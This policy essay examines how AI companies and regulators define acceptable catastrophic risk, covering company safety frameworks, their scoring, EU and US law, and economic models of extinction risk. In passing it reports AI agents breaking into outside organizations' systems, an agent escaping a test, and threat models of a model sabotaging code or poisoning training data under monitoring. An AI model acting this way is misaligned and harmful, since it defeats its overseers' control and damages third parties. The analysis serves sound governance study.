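For sabotage, Anthropic first argues that its earlier models and training methods give little reason to expect dangerous goals. It then reports that tests found no consistent goals of that kind in Claude Opus 4.6, and argues that the model isn't capable enough to have deceived the testers. It adds that the model has limited ability to reason in ways people cannot see or to carry out long tasks unaided. Finally, it examines eight ways sabotage could lead to disaster, from planting flaws in code to corrupting the training data of later models, and considers how well its monitoring would catch each one.

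The report doesn't give a probability for "very low" or say what level of risk would be too high. "Very low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, a difference that matters enormously for harms on the scale of human extinction. Anthropic concludes that, since the risks are low, its work to date passes "a societal cost-benefit test, by keeping our company in position" to do beneficial things, such as setting an example of safe practice and informing the world about AI. Much of the benefit it counts is thus its own place at the frontier, and the argument against a unilateral pause also assumes that this place is valuable.

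METR reviewed the report's section on automated research as a trial of outside review. Most of Anthropic's tests had become too easy to be informative, so the rating rested mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who judged how close the model was to replacing a junior researcher. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion of "very low" risk, but this finding had no automatic consequence under the policy.

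The next report, in August 2026, raised its rating of the risk from misaligned AI in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Anthropic cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios. The company also disclosed an internal system, "Model 2", that was slightly more capable overall than its best released model. Staff were using it heavily, but Anthropic had no plans to release it. The company was also less confident than before in its assessment of automated research. Anthropic continued development. This is the gradual movement Painter had worried about, although the company did announce it.

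The August report also undermined February's rating for known weapons, which had relied on filters meant to block help with biological weapons. From May 2025 to April 2026, those filters had not run on about 133 million contractor conversations with Anthropic's models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Mowshowitz, who had been skeptical of Risk Reports, wrote in *Anthropic Risk Report* that he had been wrong, because Anthropic was revealing alarming things it had no obligation to disclose.

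## Twelve company frameworks and the risk levels they leave undefined

By May 2024, only OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published policies similar to Anthropic's. That month, at the AI Seoul Summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to set out thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them adequately. They also promised not to develop or release a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

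METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia, Cohere, G42, Magic and Naver. Six signatories, including Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, had published none when the nonprofit SaferAI compared the frameworks in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*.

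Whether a risk is tolerable depends on its probability as well as its severity, so a company that fully kept the Seoul promise would state both. None of the twelve companies states a probability. METR counts nine that use capability thresholds.

### The wording of three frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that accelerates AI research. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. The table quotes these two companies' 2025 versions, and the text below it describes what has changed.

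| Company | Threshold | What happens when a model crosses it | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High: the model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm. Critical: it creates a new kind of threat without precedent | High: safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. Critical: development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | The company's leadership, advised by a Safety Advisory Group of senior staff. A board committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them |
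| Google DeepMind | Critical Capability Level: without mitigation, the model may pose a "heightened risk of severe harm" | Google DeepMind recommends stronger security against theft and prepares a safety case for its safeguards | An unnamed "appropriate governance function" |
| Meta | Critical: the model would "uniquely enable" one of the catastrophes on Meta's list | Meta stops development if it cannot mitigate the risk | A leadership team |

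OpenAI describes its thresholds in the most detail. A model is High for biology if it gives someone with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known biological threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It is Critical for self-improvement if it can produce a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for example in four weeks, and sustain that pace for several months. OpenAI is much less precise about the response these thresholds require. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical blog post, objects that the company specifies no level of assurance for its safeguards and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". At the Critical level, OpenAI has to stop, but it also sets the conditions for starting again.

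Google DeepMind has made some of its thresholds vaguer. Until 2025, its threshold for automated AI research mentioned doubling the 2020–2024 pace of progress. The September 2025 version mentions only a substantial acceleration "from historical rates". The same revision removed the names of three internal councils that reviewed decisions. In April 2026 the company added a section on governance and, in some areas, a further tier called Tracked Capability Levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the new tier an improvement but the governance section thin.

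Meta's framework starts with catastrophes and works back to the capabilities that could cause them. One of the catastrophes it lists is a fully automated break-in at a large company whose networks follow best security practices. The framework originally covered two areas, cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and the 2026 version adds loss of control.

All three companies leave the decision with executives. OpenAI's leadership can reject the Safety Advisory Group's advice or decide without consulting the group. Outsiders can't tell which body at Google DeepMind could stop a release against the executives' wishes, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card on AI companies. One of the index's reviewers noted that Meta's framework gives the board no power over deployment.

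### How SaferAI scored the frameworks

SaferAI turned the risk management model of Campos and colleagues, which draws on aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, into 65 weighted criteria. The criteria fall into four equally weighted dimensions: identifying risks, analyzing and evaluating them, treating (reducing) them, and governance. Researchers scored each of the 12 companies on every criterion, giving 780 scores that could range from 0 percent for no mention to 100 percent for the highest possible standard. They scored firm commitments ("we will") higher than tentative ones ("we may consider"). Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others reviewed them all.

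Anthropic scored highest, at 34 percent, for the policy it had before February 2026. OpenAI scored 33 percent, and Cohere scored lowest, at 8 percent. The median was 18 percent. A company that copied the best of the twelve frameworks on each criterion would score 54 percent, so most could do far better by adopting provisions that already exist.

OpenAI's total is the average of 32 percent for identifying risks, 28 for analysis and evaluation, 38 for treatment and 35 for governance. These are some of the scores behind it:

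| Criterion | OpenAI's score | SaferAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Covers the known areas of risk | 63% | OpenAI divides the risks of autonomous models into several types and tracks each |
| Describes the harm it will not accept | 50% | OpenAI defines severe harm as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage |
| Gives a probability as well as a severity | 10% | OpenAI does not say what chance of severe harm it would accept |
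| Explains how it set its limit | 0% | OpenAI describes no outside advice or public input |
| Says how good its protection against misuse must be | 75% | OpenAI sets separate aims for resisting tricks, monitoring use and vetting users |
| Says how secure a model must be against theft | 10% | OpenAI does not state what would be sufficient |
| Commits to halting if safeguards fall short | 50% | OpenAI would halt development at the Critical level, but does not mention withdrawing a released model |
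| Has a committee that advises on risk | 90% | The Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations |
| Has internal auditors check its risk management | 0% | OpenAI mentions none |

The second, third and fourth rows make up OpenAI's score for defining a risk tolerance, SaferAI's term for the most risk a company will accept. OpenAI scores 16 percent, second to Meta, which scores 22 percent because it lists specific outcomes to prevent in each area, such as widespread economic damage from automated fraud. xAI scores 13 percent, and the other nine companies score below 10. OpenAI can therefore describe a catastrophe in some detail and have an elaborate procedure for deciding whether to proceed, without stating what probability of catastrophe it would refuse to accept.

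The scores measure what companies write rather than what they do, so a company that ignores its good written promises still scores well, and one with good private practices scores badly if its framework is brief. SaferAI gives the example of xAI, which had promised to share its test results but released Grok 4 without the usual report. The researchers also checked whether a company had a threshold, but not whether it was in the right place. SaferAI is not disinterested, because three of the study's authors helped write the model it uses as a benchmark, and the organization helped third-placed G42 write its framework. None of this affects the finding about probabilities, which anyone can check by reading the twelve documents.

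Seven outside experts reached a similar view in the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index, which graded nine companies on evidence gathered up to June 3, 2026. They gave Anthropic a B- for its safety framework, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D. The report found that thresholds are "rarely quantitative", as in earlier editions, so the public cannot tell what evidence would lead a company to strengthen its safeguards. This was true even though the reviewers had newer versions of several frameworks. The index is not a fully independent check, because it uses SaferAI's indicators and some of SaferAI's evidence, although its own reviewers did the grading. The institute also campaigns on the subject, and one of its indicators rewards companies for endorsing a call to prohibit superintelligence.

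### Why companies avoid numbers

The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, gives the industry's reasons for leaving risk levels undefined in its 2025 report on thresholds. The Forum points out that AI lacks a failure record like the nuclear industry's, and that developers must anticipate what future models will be able to do and how attackers will use them. Developers' numerical estimates often come from asking experts. The abilities that make a model dangerous are also closely related to those that make it useful. For example, the biology that speeds up drug discovery also helps someone make a weapon. In a passage METR reproduces, Microsoft defends its qualitative thresholds as flexible enough for a science that is still young.

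The Forum adds a political reason. It says acceptable risk is a matter of social values, and that companies can be open about their own thresholds but the final decision needs public debate and "appropriate governance structures". This is a fair point about legitimacy, but companies release models without waiting for that debate, and every release involves a judgment that the remaining risk is low enough.

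Campos and colleagues observe that this judgment already implies a limit, which is the main answer to the companies. SaferAI points out that writing the limit down would let outsiders check decisions against it and would make any later weakening visible. A written limit might also help the company's staff, who otherwise have no agreed standard for judging whether safeguards are strong enough.

OpenAI's more recent conduct weakens the argument that numbers are impossible. In May 2026 it published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet new legal requirements. In it, the company says it estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. It does not release a model whose remaining risk is above "acceptable risk levels" unless it adds safeguards that bring the risk down. Applying this rule requires a limit to compare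 the estimates with, but neither this document nor the Preparedness Framework gives an acceptable probability for the harms it covers. The new document defines a serious harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, far below the thousands of deaths in the Preparedness Framework.

A company can also state a limit on risk before it can accurately measure whether it has met that limit. The limit is a value judgment about how much danger the company thinks it may impose on others, separate from the factual estimate of the risk, which can have a wide margin of error. Ziosi and colleagues describe a standard procedure in which an organization sets its criteria for acceptable risk during planning, before it identifies and analyzes risks. A developer that leaves this until the end will choose its standard when a finished model is waiting and it already knows which standard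 the model would pass.

A numerical criterion achieves little, however, if it doesn't measure the relevant risk. xAI's framework of August 2025 contained one of the few numerical acceptance criteria in the industry. To release a model, the company required it to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. The post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* argues that MASK has almost nothing to do with the risk of catastrophe from a misaligned model. A limit on the probability of catastrophe would address that risk directly but, unlike a MASK score, would be very hard to check.

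Ziosi and colleagues' review, led from Oxford, divides the open problems of AI risk management into those where scientists disagree, those where AI practice conflicts with established risk management, and those where everyone knows what to do but few do it. SaferAI's results suggest that governance belongs mostly to the last group. A company that adopted the best existing governance provisions would score 75 percent, but the median company scores 20. For analyzing and evaluating risk, even the best existing provisions would earn only 39 percent, which suggests that some of the methods don't exist yet. Companies can appoint an internal auditor or give a named person the power to stop a release without a scientific breakthrough, but they may well need one to credibly estimate the chance that a model will help cause a pandemic.

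### Measuring risk against what is already available

Most companies avoid the problem of absolute risk by assessing how much risk a model adds to a baseline. The choice of baseline can affect whether a model crosses a threshold. OpenAI compares a model's biological help with that of tools available in 2021, and Anthropic used a 2023 baseline, so their baselines don't change as models improve. Meta asks whether an outcome is "net new" compared with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. Microsoft includes models that anyone can download in its baseline. These last two baselines move, so a model that would have crossed the threshold last year may fall below it today just because a competitor has released something similar.

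The comparison can also affect how strong the safeguards must be. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm this rigorously and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other developer. Google's clause is looser. Google says its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others adopt similar ones, and since September 2025 it has allowed a small increase in risk relative to competitors to count in favor of releasing a model. Anthropic has had a similar clause since 2024.

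The "boiling frog" effect gets faster when a company's allowance is a share of the existing risk rather than a fixed amount. Suppose two companies together release eight models a year, and the yearly chance of a catastrophic attack starts at 1 percent. Each company allows a new model to raise the existing risk by no more than a tenth, and each model uses the full allowance.

| Release | Yearly risk before | Yearly risk after | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the start |
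|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1.00% | 1.10% | One tenth higher | 1.1 times |
| 8th (end of year 1) | 1.95% | 2.14% | One tenth higher | 2.1 times |
| 16th (end of year 2) | 4.18% | 4.59% | One tenth higher | 4.6 times |
| 24th (end of year 3) | 8.95% | 9.85% | One tenth higher | 9.8 times |

The twenty-fourth model adds 0.9 percentage points, nearly as much as the total risk at the start, and passes the same test as the first. If the companies had refused to let risk more than double from the original 1 percent, they could not have released the eighth model. The Frontier Model Forum calls this danger "risk creep" and adds that one irresponsible developer can shift the baseline for everyone.

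OpenAI's promise to stay more protective than its rival partly guards against this. If every developer made the same promise, none could be the first to relax, because each would need a rival with weaker safeguards to justify it. But not every developer has made it, and some have no framework at all. If one of these developers released a comparable model with filters that stopped half of all dangerous requests, OpenAI could weaken its own filters until they stopped slightly more than half and still keep the promise. Protection would then depend on the other condition, that overall risk must not meaningfully increase, which OpenAI itself judges.

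There is still a good case for using marginal risk. If an attacker can download a model that explains how to make a nerve agent, another company's refusal to answer the same question prevents very little, while its filters still turn away chemists with legitimate questions. OpenAI says it included the clause because a rival's unguarded model limits how much OpenAI's safeguards can achieve. The Forum argues that a permanently fixed baseline would put careful developers at a disadvantage and ignore changes in the world that have nothing to do with AI. Using marginal risk also avoids attributing to a model the risk from information that has been in libraries for decades.

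This argument is stronger for some dangers than for others. An attacker who needs one piece of advice can get it from either of two models, so the second adds little risk. But a model that might sabotage its developer's work or escape its control is no safer because a competitor's model is also unreliable, and having two such models means two chances of disaster. OpenAI's clause nevertheless applies to all three of its areas, including AI self-improvement, where the company itself is concerned that people could lose control of the system.

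The Forum suggests that each developer commit to safety standards at least as strict as the industry's current ones, and share enough about its safeguards for others to do the same. This would stop a company from falling behind its competitors on safety, but all of them could still drift together, as the two companies in the example do.

### Whether a threshold has ever stopped a model

METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the frameworks and for halting development in eight. SaferAI scored none of the halting commitments above 50 percent. By the summer of 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned their pledges to pause unilaterally. There are few documented cases of a company withholding a model because it reached a threshold.

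The clearest example is OpenAI's Astra. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that OpenAI could not rule out Critical hacking abilities in the model after several days of tests, and the company slowed its release. If a model is definitely Critical, the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group judges whether a model has reached that threshold, and "cannot rule out" could be read as meaning that it has or that it has not. However, OpenAI had written in May that it had treated models as over a threshold when it could not rule out that they were. A pause at the company followed in September 2026.

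Anthropic held back its Mythos model in the first half of 2026, after the model found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers and wrote programs to exploit them. The decision showed significant restraint, but it is poor evidence for thresholds. Anthropic made a judgment about a particular model, and the table of plans and recommendations that opens its policy does not include hacking among the threats. In June, Anthropic released a successor with safeguards, Fable 5, to the public. Within days the US Commerce Department, which did not need a company threshold to act, ordered Anthropic to suspend the model, citing national security.

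A draft of xAI's framework set specific limits on capability, and Grok 4, released in July 2025, exceeded the ones for cyberattacks. The final framework, published in August, left those limits out. SaferAI reports this sequence but does not show that the test results caused the change. Even so, a company that can rewrite its limits after seeing the results can always comply with them. xAI has since replaced the August document with its *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026).

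## European and American law: the company writes the criterion and the state checks it

Since August 2025, the European Union has required developers of the most capable AI models to assess and reduce the risk that those models cause large-scale harm. A California law with a similar purpose took effect in January 2026, and New York's is due to follow in January 2027. All three let the developer decide how much risk is acceptable, but the developer must have a written rule for deciding, and a government can punish it for ignoring that rule.

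### What the EU Code requires

The EU's AI Act reserves its strictest duties on general-purpose models for those with "systemic risk". It presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The Act describes the duties only briefly, so the European Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of a General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter* sets out one way to comply.

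Signing the Code is voluntary. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it, according to Soares's *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (2026). xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta has not signed any of it. Under Article 55 of the Act, a company that has not signed the Code must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance".

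A signatory must set acceptance criteria for at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. For each risk, it defines measurable tiers of capability, including at least one that its model has not reached. It must explain how it uses the tiers to judge whether a risk is acceptable and why that method works. It must also add a safety margin, because tests can underestimate a model, later improvements can make it more capable, and attackers can defeat safeguards. The company may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if the risks meet its criteria.

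### One model's path through the Code

A hypothetical company is preparing a model called Heron (all figures are invented). To measure hacking ability, it runs its models against 20 simulated corporate networks. A model that breaks into at least 10 of them without human help is in Tier 2. The company will release a Tier 2 model only with filters that skilled testers cannot defeat in 40 hours of work. It justifies the 40-hour threshold with a survey of security experts, who think few criminal groups would spend longer. Because the Code also calls for forecasts, the company estimates that it will have its first Tier 2 model within nine months. It sends all this, unredacted, to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

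In the full tests before release, Heron breaks into eight networks. That is below the threshold but within the company's safety margin of three networks, so the company treats Heron as a Tier 2 model. Its testers then defeat the filters in 15 hours. By the company's own criterion the risk is unacceptable, so it cannot release Heron. It strengthens the filters and repeats the whole assessment, and this time they hold for 60 hours.

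By the day of release, the company must normally give the AI Office a Model Report that explains in detail why the remaining risk is acceptable. The report must also name the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold, such as someone publishing a reliable way around the filters. The company must update the report if one of these conditions occurs, and generally every six months regardless while Heron is among its most capable models. If Heron contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the company must make an initial report within five days of learning of Heron's involvement.

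If the company had required the filters to hold for only 10 hours, Heron would have passed the first time. The chapter doesn't state how many hours would be enough, or what chance of a successful attack would be too high. Companies must estimate the probability and severity of each harm, but they may do so in words such as "moderate", and the chapter's example of a numerical estimate leaves the figures blank, as "X-Y%". The chapter's definition of acceptance criteria is circular: they are the criteria a company uses to decide whether its risks are acceptable. The real constraint is the duty to justify the criterion, so much depends on how the AI Office responds to a weak justification.

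OpenAI's and Anthropic's frameworks allow the company, in some circumstances, to relax its criterion because a competitor has been careless, but nothing in the Code's rules on acceptance does. A company could try to write a comparison with competitors into its criterion, and the AI Office would then have to decide whether other companies' behavior can make a model's risk acceptable. The Code's duty to protect a model against theft does depend on what else is available, since it lapses if the model is less capable than one that anyone can already download.

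### Who can reject a company's criterion

The Code has no approval step. The company submits its documents and can release the model without waiting for an answer. The Commission's power to intervene comes from the Act itself.

*Article 93*, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, lets the Commission request that a developer reduce a risk if an evaluation of the model has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model. These powers concern the model and its safeguards, and the article doesn't mention acceptance criteria. In Heron's case, the Commission could evaluate the model, conclude that 10 hours of resistance was far too little and require better filters. This would effectively reject the criterion, but probably after people had begun using the model.

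A developer that refuses risks a fine under *Article 101* of up to 3 percent of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same maximum applies to breaking the Act's rules, withholding information and denying the Commission access to a model. Christoph calculates in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (2026) that 3 percent would exceed €9 billion for Google's parent company, Alphabet. The Court of Justice of the European Union can cancel, reduce or increase a fine.

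The duties have applied since August 2, 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The European Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use formal powers if these are not enough. For companies that have signed the Code, it focuses on whether they follow it.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24 and asked developers of models with systemic risk extra questions, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In September, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken into outside organizations' systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order". He added that the Commission could recall models in extreme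 cases. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, considers it new for the Commission to publicly link a possible recall to particular incidents.

By October the AI Office had questioned both companies about those break-ins and found the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), a summary of reporting by Euronews. The case may depend on whether the Act covers models that escape from a test, as the OpenAI agent did, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Code clearly calls for companies to manage risks during development as well as after release, but it is voluntary and cannot extend the Act it interprets. By early December, the only reported enforcement was questions and warnings.

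### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies mainly to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes its developer's or user's control.

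This definition gives a severity but no probability. A developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies. The state does not judge whether the thresholds are strict enough. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company that breaks its own framework or makes materially false statements about it. But a company can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause would have been lawful under such a rule.

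New York's legislature originally chose a different approach. The RAISE Act, which it passed in June 2025, prohibited large developers from releasing a model if this would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. This standard also set no numerical limit on risk, but courts have long experience of applying the word "unreasonable" to other dangerous activities, and a company could not have met the standard simply by following its own policy. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed the prohibition and brought the act close to California's law.

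| | EU AI Act and Code | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Systemic risk, with no figure for deaths or damage | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage | The same as California |
| Who decides what risk is acceptable | The company, which must justify its criterion to the AI Office | The company, which must publish and follow its framework | The company, which must publish and follow its framework |
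| Can the regulator have a model withdrawn? | Yes | No | No |
| Maximum penalty | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Status in December 2026 | In force, and enforceable since August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |

For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the maximum fine is $600 million under the European law and $1 million per violation under the Californian one. The Californian fine equals about half an hour's revenue. The American laws can still matter because they turn a published promise into a legal duty and give employees and journalists a standard for checking a company's conduct, but they do little about a framework that was weak from the start.

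### What OpenAI's blueprint would hand to government

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI proposed that Congress base a national law on the laws of California, New York and Illinois. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) says that democratic governments should make decisions about the pace of AI and that these decisions "should not be left to any one lab, company, or special interest group".

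The main new power would go to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that already tests models by agreement with their developers. Once CAISI had enough expertise, developers of the most capable models would have to submit them for evaluation before public release. CAISI would assess each model's capabilities, safeguards and remaining risk, and recommend improvements, but it would not "approve or block deployments". If CAISI missed a deadline set by law, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty.

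Suppose CAISI concluded that Heron's filters were too weak and recommended a month's delay. The company would have to publish the finding and its response, but it could reject the advice and release Heron the same day. OpenAI also wants companies to remain liable for severe harms, so the company might have to pay damages later if Heron caused one. The government would learn much more about models before their release, but companies would still decide whether to release them. On this point the blueprint gives the government less power than the Commission already has in Europe.

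The blueprint would also do less to control the pace of AI development than its opening principle suggests. CAISI would measure progress toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better ones, and advise policymakers on whether safeguards were keeping up. No agency would gain the power to slow development, so if CAISI's advice was alarming, Congress would have to pass another law. Meanwhile, the blueprint would override state laws on the same risks.

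Khan (2026) reviewed OpenAI's blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, provision by provision for the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank. Khan points out that OpenAI never defines "severe risk", although the rules on evaluation, whistleblowers and liability all depend on it. The blueprint requires yearly independent audits of whether a company follows its own framework, so an auditor could approve a company that had faithfully applied a reckless criterion.

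Khan's most practical worry is that Congress could override SB 53 before its replacement works. A statute can do that as soon as it passes, but there are no agreed ways yet to measure recursive self-improvement or loss of control. Khan also contrasts the blueprint with a plan Anthropic published eight days later, under which the government could block or reverse a release, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

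OpenAI argues that a new institution should build up its skills before it takes on more authority. This is reasonable for the first few years, because an agency with a veto and too few testers would delay safe and dangerous models alike. But the blueprint sets no date or condition for giving CAISI a veto, so a temporary arrangement could easily become permanent.

### Whether the state should set the level

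Newman, Raman and colleagues (2025), five researchers associated with the University of California, Berkeley, argue in *How to Say No to the Next AI Release* that companies "must not be the only ones deciding what is 'safe enough'" because everyone bears the risks. Food and drug makers also know their products better than anyone else does, but governments don't let them be the sole judges of safety. Newman and colleagues find it "chilling" that Google alone decided where its threshold lay, whether a model had crossed it and what to do next. They want governments, academics and civil society to help set the thresholds.

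A common level of acceptable risk would also treat companies alike. Current laws let two companies with identical models reach opposite conclusions about whether the risk is acceptable, and the one with the laxer criterion gets to market first, which rewards tolerating more risk. If every developer had to meet the same limit, being cautious would put each of them at less of a competitive disadvantage.

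The main objection is that regulators don't know enough. Soares reports that the AI Office had 145 staff in July 2026, 38 of them on its AI safety team. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had recommended 100 for that team, and much higher pay to attract them. The office can also draw on a panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Khan observes that the US government lacks access to the models, the latest testing methods and the developers' own specialists. She thinks it could gain that access, and that with only about five frontier companies to cover, government testing might be faster and more independent than a new private industry of assessors.

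This lack of knowledge matters less for setting a limit, which is a value judgment, than for checking whether a company has met it, where the objection is strong. If Congress set a limit of 1 in 10,000 per year, every developer could submit an estimate just below it, and a regulator without its own methods could not refute any of them.

Critics also say that fixed figures go out of date. The AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, for example, covered a handful of models when the Act passed. By July 2025 the Code's drafters, who had written their chapter for 5 to 15 companies, were citing estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years. A legal list of dangerous capabilities or required filters would probably age just as badly. But these are all proxies for risk. A limit on the probability of mass death would not go out of date as models improved, because people would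 have no more reason to accept those deaths than before.

Any numerical limit would be somewhat arbitrary, as are the limits for nuclear reactors and the unstated limits AI companies apply now. But voters can at least ask a government to change a limit it has published.

A regulator could also judge each company's case before release without setting a number, the kind of system Karnofsky favors. The regulator would then need only enough expertise to recognize a bad argument. The drawback is the discretion this gives the regulator. Khan warns that an agency that keeps revising its standards is open to influence from the most technically capable party it deals with, which here means the companies. She proposes that the agency give public notice of changes, invite comments and state its reasons.

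Europe could move some way toward this without a new law. The Commission already receives each signatory's criterion and its justification, and can act against a model if it finds the risk too high. If it publicly explained its reasons for acting, other developers would learn roughly how much risk it tolerates and could no longer treat the choice of criterion as entirely their own.

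## Calculations of how much risk the benefits of AI would justify

Companies and lawmakers have mostly avoided putting a number on acceptable risk. A few economists and a philosopher have calculated how large a chance of human extinction the benefits of AI would justify. Their answers range from almost zero to 97 percent, depending mostly on how they value extra wealth and longer lives, and on whether they count people not yet born.

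### Faster growth against a chance of extinction

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, imagines a planner who decides for everyone whether to use an advanced AI. The AI would raise economic growth from 2 percent a year to 10 percent, a figure Jones chose to give AI the benefit of the doubt. But there is a one-time probability *δ* that it kills everybody. If *U* is the total well-being that people can expect, the planner should go ahead when

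(1 − *δ*) × *U*(with AI) > *U*(without AI)

This means going ahead whenever the risk is below a cut-off, *δ*\* = 1 − *U*(without AI) / *U*(with AI).

Calculating *U* requires a utility function, which converts a person's yearly consumption into well-being. Jones sets the utility of death at zero and today's average consumption at 1, and he chooses functions that make a year of life worth six times a year's consumption. That ratio comes from the United States, where a year of life is usually estimated to be worth about $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year.

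The functions differ in their curvature, *γ*, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Utility is logarithmic when *γ* = 1, with *u*(*c*) = 6 + ln *c*, and is *u*(*c*) = 7 − 1/*c* when *γ* = 2. Both functions equal 6 at today's consumption, *c* = 1. The planner discounts future well-being by 2 percent a year, of which 1 percentage point reflects a preference for the present and 1 reflects ordinary deaths. If consumption grows at rate *g*, total discounted well-being is 6/0.02 + *g*/0.02² when *γ* = 1 and 7/0.02 − 1/(0.02 + *g*) when *γ* = 2.

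| Utility function | *U* without AI (2% growth) | *U* with AI (10% growth) | Cut-off risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic (*γ* = 1) | 350 | 550 | 36% |
| More sharply curved (*γ* = 2) | 325 | 341.7 | 4.9% |

Jones's own figure for the first case is 35 percent, because he uses a curvature of 1.01. At *γ* = 3, the cut-off drops to 1.9 percent.

The answer changes so much because the two functions assign different values to extra wealth for people who are already rich. Under logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, and at 10 percent growth consumption doubles about every seven years. With *γ* = 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and the total can never exceed 7. The average American already has 6 of those 7 units, so greater wealth could add at most one more, while extinction would take away all six.

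Jones also considers an extreme case, a "singularity" in which AI makes consumption infinite overnight. With *γ* = 2, the cut-off for acceptable risk rises only to 7.1 percent. With logarithmic utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds this result unappealing, and it is one reason to doubt that function. Growiec and Prettner find the same divide in a related model in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025). When curvature is above 1, their planner tolerates very little extinction risk, however much AI speeds up growth.

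### When AI also lengthens lives

The cut-offs are much higher if AI also improves medicine. If it halves the yearly chance of dying, from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, life expectancy doubles from 100 years to 200. The total discount falls to 1.5 percent, because more people live to enjoy the later years. With *γ* = 2, *U* rises to 7/0.015 − 1/0.115, or about 458, and the cut-off becomes 1 − 325/458, or 29 percent.

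| Curvature | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

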